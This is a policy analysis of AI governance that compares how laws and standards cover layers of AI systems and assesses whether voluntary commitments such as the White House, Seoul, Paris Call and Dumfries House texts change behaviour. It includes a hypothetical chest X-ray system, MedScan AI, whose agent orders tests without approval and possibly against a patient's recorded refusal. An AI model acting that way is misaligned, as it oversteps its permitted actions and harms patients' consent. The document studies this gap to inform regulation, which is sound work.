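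| Layer | EU AI Act | India's data law | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | China | US federal and state law | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source data | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Retrieval | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Model | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Output | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Memory | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
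| Action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Feedback | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |

The first four layers average 1.9 and the last four average 1.0. Only NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, score any points for the agent layer, and both are voluntary.

The scores are the researchers' own reading of the texts, and some don't fit the scale. NIST's framework gets 3 for two layers, although voluntary guidance should get 1. If both voluntary texts were capped at 1, the two averages would be 1.5 and 0.9, so the gap would shrink but remain. China gets 0 for the agent layer although its non-binding safety framework mentions agents, whereas NIST gets 1 for a mention. The comparison leaves out Singapore's guidance on agents.

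Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate a gap in regulation with MedScan AI, an invented system that reads chest X-rays. At a rural Indian health centre with no doctor on duty, it can order a further test for some patients without anyone's approval. It might do so even if a patient's notes say she has declined more tests. They call a layer of a system "compliant yet ungoverned" when the company has obeyed every applicable rule, but no rule deals specifically with that layer and the rules would neither have prevented nor recorded a harm that starts there. In their view, this describes MedScan's agent and action layers. Even the EU's AI Act would mainly require that someone be able to stop the system, and would not settle whether it should be allowed to order tests.

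That probably overstates the gap in the EU, where a provider must reduce foreseeable risks and build in logging. General law on medical consent might also protect a patient who had refused a test. A score of 0 means that no provision deals specifically with agents, but someone could still be liable under other provisions.

The book's account of finance shows how a function-based rule can fill the gap. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. The rule covers automated decisions because legislators wrote it to regulate the decision, not the technology. Medical device law is less helpful, since India's rules have no category for a device that books appointments or orders tests.

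A similar rule for healthcare could require every hospital to list the actions its AI may take alone, block all others and record whose instructions the system followed. The software firm would have to build the controls, and the hospital would decide what to allow. They could use the logs that the AI Act already requires rather than keep a second set. The rule would be harder to apply when a hospital links agents from several suppliers, because no single company is the provider of the whole chain.

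Existing rules cover poor data and weak models better than they cover agents acting alone. India's government has proposed a national database of AI incidents. If investigators recorded the layer where each failure began and the rules that applied to it, legislators could see whether most harm starts with agents or still comes from data and models.

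## Whether voluntary principles change what companies and governments do

Only two sets of rules in that comparison scored anything for AI agents. Both are voluntary, so they help only if organisations act on them. Some people think voluntary principles prepare the way for law, because legislators can use their wording and critics can quote them as a standard when a company falls short. Others think the principles replace law and mainly protect reputations, which they call "ethics washing".

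### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, argued in a 2019 article that industry encourages ethical debate to buy time and delay effective regulation. By his account, he and a colleague had the job of drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. He wrote that the group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable", and that members from industry then insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. The published guidelines list these uses as examples of "critical concerns". By Metzinger's count, only four of the 52 members were ethicists. He still thought the guidelines were better than anything the United States or China had.

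Later events support him only in part. The EU banned social scoring in the AI Act, and the ban has applied since February 2025, so one of the deleted red lines became law in under six years. The Act still does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military uses.

Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) doesn't depend on anybody's motives. He noticed that AI principles look much like the classic principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, and argued that AI development lacks four things that make those principles work in medicine:

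- A shared aim: doctors have a duty to put their patients first, while developers mostly answer to employers and shareholders.
- A professional history: medicine has long-established norms about what a good doctor does.
- Proven methods for turning a principle into a decision in a particular case.
- Accountability: a doctor who behaves badly can be sued or lose her licence.

In the hospital case, a nurse could lose her registration for ignoring a patient, but the engineer who trained the triage product on city records has no licence that could be revoked.

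The history of medicine offers some support to both sides. In 1964, the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, a non-binding text on research ethics. US government researchers in the Tuskegee study, who were leaving Black men with syphilis untreated, continued for another eight years, until a newspaper exposed them in 1972. Congress then passed a law on research ethics, and regulators gave review boards the power to stop a study. The declaration hadn't stopped the researchers, but when the scandal broke, reformers already had an agreed account of what was wrong with the study.

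### From the EU guidelines to the AI Act

The EU provides the best evidence for the view that voluntary principles prepare the way for law. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wrote in the explanatory memorandum that it had based the requirements for high-risk systems on the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. Ferrario points out that the legislature took the guidelines into account when setting its rules. The final Act also cites the guidelines, and its Recital 27 lists all seven of their requirements but calls them non-binding.

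The legislature made some parts of the seven requirements binding and left others voluntary or to different laws.

| Requirement of 2019 | Binding under the AI Act | Voluntary, or left to other law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Oversight of high-risk systems (Articles 14 and 26) | Oversight of most other systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems (Article 15) | The same qualities in most other systems |
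| Privacy and data governance | Quality of data for high-risk systems (Article 10) | Privacy, which EU data protection law already covered |
| Transparency | Instructions for deployers (Article 13); telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Explanations of most low-risk outputs |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checking data for bias (Article 10); accessibility for disabled people (Article 16) | Diverse design teams; consulting the people affected (Article 95) |
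| Societal and environmental well-being | Documenting the energy use of some general-purpose models | Nearly everything else (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Documentation, logs, incident reports and complaints (Articles 11, 12, 73 and 85) | Compensation, which comes from liability law |

All seven requirements are at least partly binding, though societal and environmental well-being only barely. Most of the binding duties are for high-risk systems and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, more than eight years after the expert group published its guidelines. The Commission proposed a law only two years after the guidelines, and most of the time since then went on negotiating the Act, writing standards and postponing deadlines. This makes it harder to argue, in defence of Metzinger, that the delay shows the guidelines bought time.

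In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an article that would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six of the seven requirements, all except accountability, however risky their AI systems were. This would have given the principles some legal force, but Parliament and the member states dropped the article in negotiations and put the requirements in the recital instead.

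The Act also had causes other than the guidelines. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019 while campaigning to lead the Commission, and the Act's conformity assessments and CE marking come from older EU product safety law. The guidelines had little influence on the chapter on general-purpose models, because the expert group hardly considered such models. Without the guidelines, the EU would probably still have passed an AI law, but its list of duties for high-risk systems might have been quite different.

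Something similar happened more quickly in California. In the findings of SB 53, legislators noted that the main developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Because of these gaps, they wrote the existing practice into the statute and made it compulsory for large developers.

### How far the OECD's definition has spread

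Lawmakers have adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system more widely than any of its principles. The EU adopted a very similar definition, and the Council of Europe repeated the OECD's 2023 wording almost exactly in Article 2 of its treaty. Texas used most of that wording in H.B. 149. In 2020, the US Congress used the 2019 version in a statute on AI research, which still contains the phrase "human-defined objectives" that the OECD has since dropped.

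These are clear cases of influence. Two legislatures could easily decide independently to require human oversight, but they wouldn't both happen to write about systems that infer outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives".

Legislators sometimes change the meaning of the wording they borrow, though. California's SB 53 uses much of the OECD's definition of an AI system to define an AI *model*. A definition is also the easiest part of a recommendation to copy because it doesn't oblige anybody to do anything, so Texas could adopt the OECD's definition without adopting any of its principles.

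The OECD relies largely on its own 2024 implementation report for evidence about the principles themselves. According to the OECD's summary, the report found that the recommendation is "a significant and useful international reference" for national policy, that adherents are implementing it and that it "remains fully relevant". The committee that wrote the report had also proposed the recommendation, and it based its proposed 2024 revisions on the report's conclusions. The committee did find faults, such as provisions that needed clarifying, but a committee assessing its own text is unlikely to conclude that governments would have done the same without it.

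Some governments would have published AI strategies without the OECD's recommendation. Canada and China published theirs in 2017, and France followed in 2018, all before the recommendation existed. A strategy that mentions fairness and safety therefore isn't good evidence of the OECD's influence, even if it came out in 2020. A better test would use a provision that the OECD added later and that few governments already required. The 2024 clause on co-operating with suppliers to manage risks is one candidate. Researchers could check how many national rules contained such a duty before May 2024, how many added one afterwards, and whether officials mentioned the OECD when they did.

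### The 2023 commitments to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and telling the public what their models can and can't do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, using only what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was a little over 50 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero.

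A company has good reasons not to publish every detail of how it guards its weights, so a zero here could mean either careless security or discretion, and an outsider can't tell which. The study also found the commitments so vague that it was often unclear what a company had to do to meet them, and the White House created no mechanism for monitoring them or informing the public.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. If OpenAI would have scored 75 percent in June 2023, the month before it made them, its 83 percent would mostly reflect what it was already doing. Nobody scored the companies on the same rubric then, so the size of any change is unknown. The ranking doesn't settle the question either, because the biggest developers may have made the greatest effort, or they may have helped choose commitments that suited what they were already doing.

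### The 2024 Seoul commitments

The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to test, because they were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies, and later twenty, each promised to publish a framework explaining how they would handle severe risks, including when they would stop developing a model.

Only three leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published a safety framework before the Seoul summit. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. These five are very unlikely to have chosen the same month by chance, so the commitment very probably caused at least some of them to publish when they did. Eight signatories missed the deadline by months and faced no formal penalty.

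In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the quality of all twelve frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, or specified which capabilities would make it pause development.

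The 35 percent and OpenAI's 83 percent measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that companies had become less careful. The White House study measured whether companies had kept their promises, which were fairly easy to keep. Stelling and colleagues judged the frameworks by the standards of other dangerous industries. Several of these researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter risk management, so they could be expected to choose demanding criteria. But they published the criteria, so a company that disagrees with its score can say which ones it considers unreasonable.

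A framework can also change after it is published. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the three leading developers, which started earliest, have retreated from their own commitments or worked around them. Its complaint counts against the expectation that early movers would set a rising standard for other companies.

### Reports on the Hiroshima code

The G7 governments' code for developers has a standard way of reporting, which the White House commitments lacked. The OECD launched this reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as identifying risks, handling incidents and marking AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

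The first twenty reports appeared that April. They came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies, some small firms and a preparatory school. The code has no threshold, so the school could decide for itself that it qualified.

The OECD analysed these reports in *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025). Large technology companies generally described more elaborate testing than smaller organisations, and most organisations had made little progress on marking AI-generated content. Because every organisation answers the same questions, readers can compare companies, which is nearly impossible when each company designs its own document. But the OECD doesn't audit or score the answers, and organisations face no penalty for not filing. All twenty volunteered, and a company with poor practices had good reason not to. The reports therefore can't show what developers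 do in general, or whether the code changed how any of the twenty behaved.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. It is not entirely clear who has signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four people from civil society, and the list was still being updated. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but listed only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed,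 although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

The signatories address governments, researchers and developers of frontier models, and affirm that everyone is responsible according to their role. The text published on Government.nl has separate passages for governments and for developers, but mentions researchers only in the joint commitments.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". This commitment is fairly specific and goes beyond the OECD's clause on overriding systems, which doesn't mention training. An inspector could ask a company to demonstrate the mechanism, but no inspector has the job of doing so.

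The commitment on outside testing is much vaguer. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no outside testing could argue that continuing to refuse it is consistent with its existing practices. In a post that Stanciuc reproduces, Macron announced that everyone had committed to better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, which makes the promise sound considerably firmer than it is.

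The signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This commitment mostly repeats existing law in the EU and requires nothing in countries that have no such standards.

Governments took on fewer duties than companies did. They recognise that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", which wouldn't include one woman's four-hour wait in an emergency department. They also commit to offering whistleblowers a confidential channel. All the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing news of incidents.

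Published versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on verification, which matters for compliance. The Élysée and Dutch versions include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Canada may have posted an earlier draft, and the word appears in the introduction rather than in the commitments. None of the three versions specifies who would verify anything, or by when.

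CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and it contains no shared limits on risk. Its most useful promise for outsiders may be to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a public repository. If the repository exists in a year and contains results that embarrass some signatories, the Paris Call will have achieved something outsiders can check.

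### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then developed a set of principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and civil society.

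The ten headings, reproduced in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), are very general. On safety, AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and "prudence at the frontier is common sense". On accountability, power over AI "should not be unaccountable", and "human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". Other headings call for fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, and for AI that improves work and education. According to Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles are for both companies and governments, which can judge their choices against them.

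*King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the accountability principle as requiring humans always to be in control of the technology. The principle's heading is narrower. A company can be fully accountable for a system that nobody was controlling at the time, and the heading applies only where the stakes are ultimate, which readers will interpret differently.

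Each principle also has practical implications. One, which Thesis9 takes from Politico, is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about them, in fields such as health, justice, education and security. This could have helped the woman in the hospital case, because the department was full of people who could have read her notes. But she would have needed to know that software had ranked her, and somebody would have needed time to hear her appeal on a night when the nurses had no time to check the list.

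The Ditchley Foundation writes that its aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". It offers the principles as values and limits for judging choices. No body checks whether companies follow them, and there are no penalties. Thesis9 argues that they will still be useful, because journalists and campaigners can point to the gap between what a company signed up to and what it did. But the foundation's announcement names the companies whose staff took part and doesn't list any signatories, so a company accused of breaking the principles could reply that its staff attended meetings but it never signed up.

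Critics would do better to quote individuals' public statements than the principles themselves. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed the principles and said developers must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". If OpenAI released a model before finishing its safety tests, quoting Osborne would embarrass the company more than quoting any of the principles' ten headings.

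Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to put the principles into practice. He said this would involve making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and being equipped to intervene. The King also asked for "more rapid and practical implementation". The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

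### Telling influence from coincidence

Several kinds of evidence can show that a principle caused a change rather than just preceded it. The EU's memorandum is one, because it names the law's source. Others are copied wording and a cluster of changes around a deadline, as with the Seoul frameworks. Internal documents would be even more persuasive if they gave a commitment as the reason a company did something expensive, such as delaying a profitable release.

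To tell whether most voluntary texts changed behaviour, researchers would need to compare organisations that signed with similar ones that didn't, before and after the signing. The figures below are invented and show the share of new models that companies let outsiders test before release.

| Companies | Year before the Paris Call | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 50 percent | 70 percent | +20 points |
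| Others | 40 percent | 55 percent | +15 points |

Testing rose by 20 points among signatories and by 15 points among companies that had promised nothing, perhaps because of new laws or pressure from customers. The Paris Call would therefore explain about 5 points of the increase at most. Even that difference may exist because firms already planning more outside testing were more willing to sign. And with only about ten companies in each group, one firm's change of policy could produce the whole difference.

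*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared American chemical companies that joined a voluntary programme called Responsible Care with similar companies that didn't. The industry had set up the programme after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow a code on safety and the environment, but at the time no outsider checked whether they did or punished those that didn't. King and Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than the companies that hadn't joined. A result from one industry can't show what AI companies will do, but it is a good reason not to treat signing a set of principles as evidence of improvement.

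King and Lenox could do this only because American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. Research on voluntary AI commitments needs similar compulsory reports from both signatories and non-signatories. California is starting to collect such reports under SB 53 and will publish a summary of critical safety incidents every year from 2027. But the summaries will be anonymous and combine all the companies, so researchers won't be able to tell which incidents came from companies that had signed the Paris Call.
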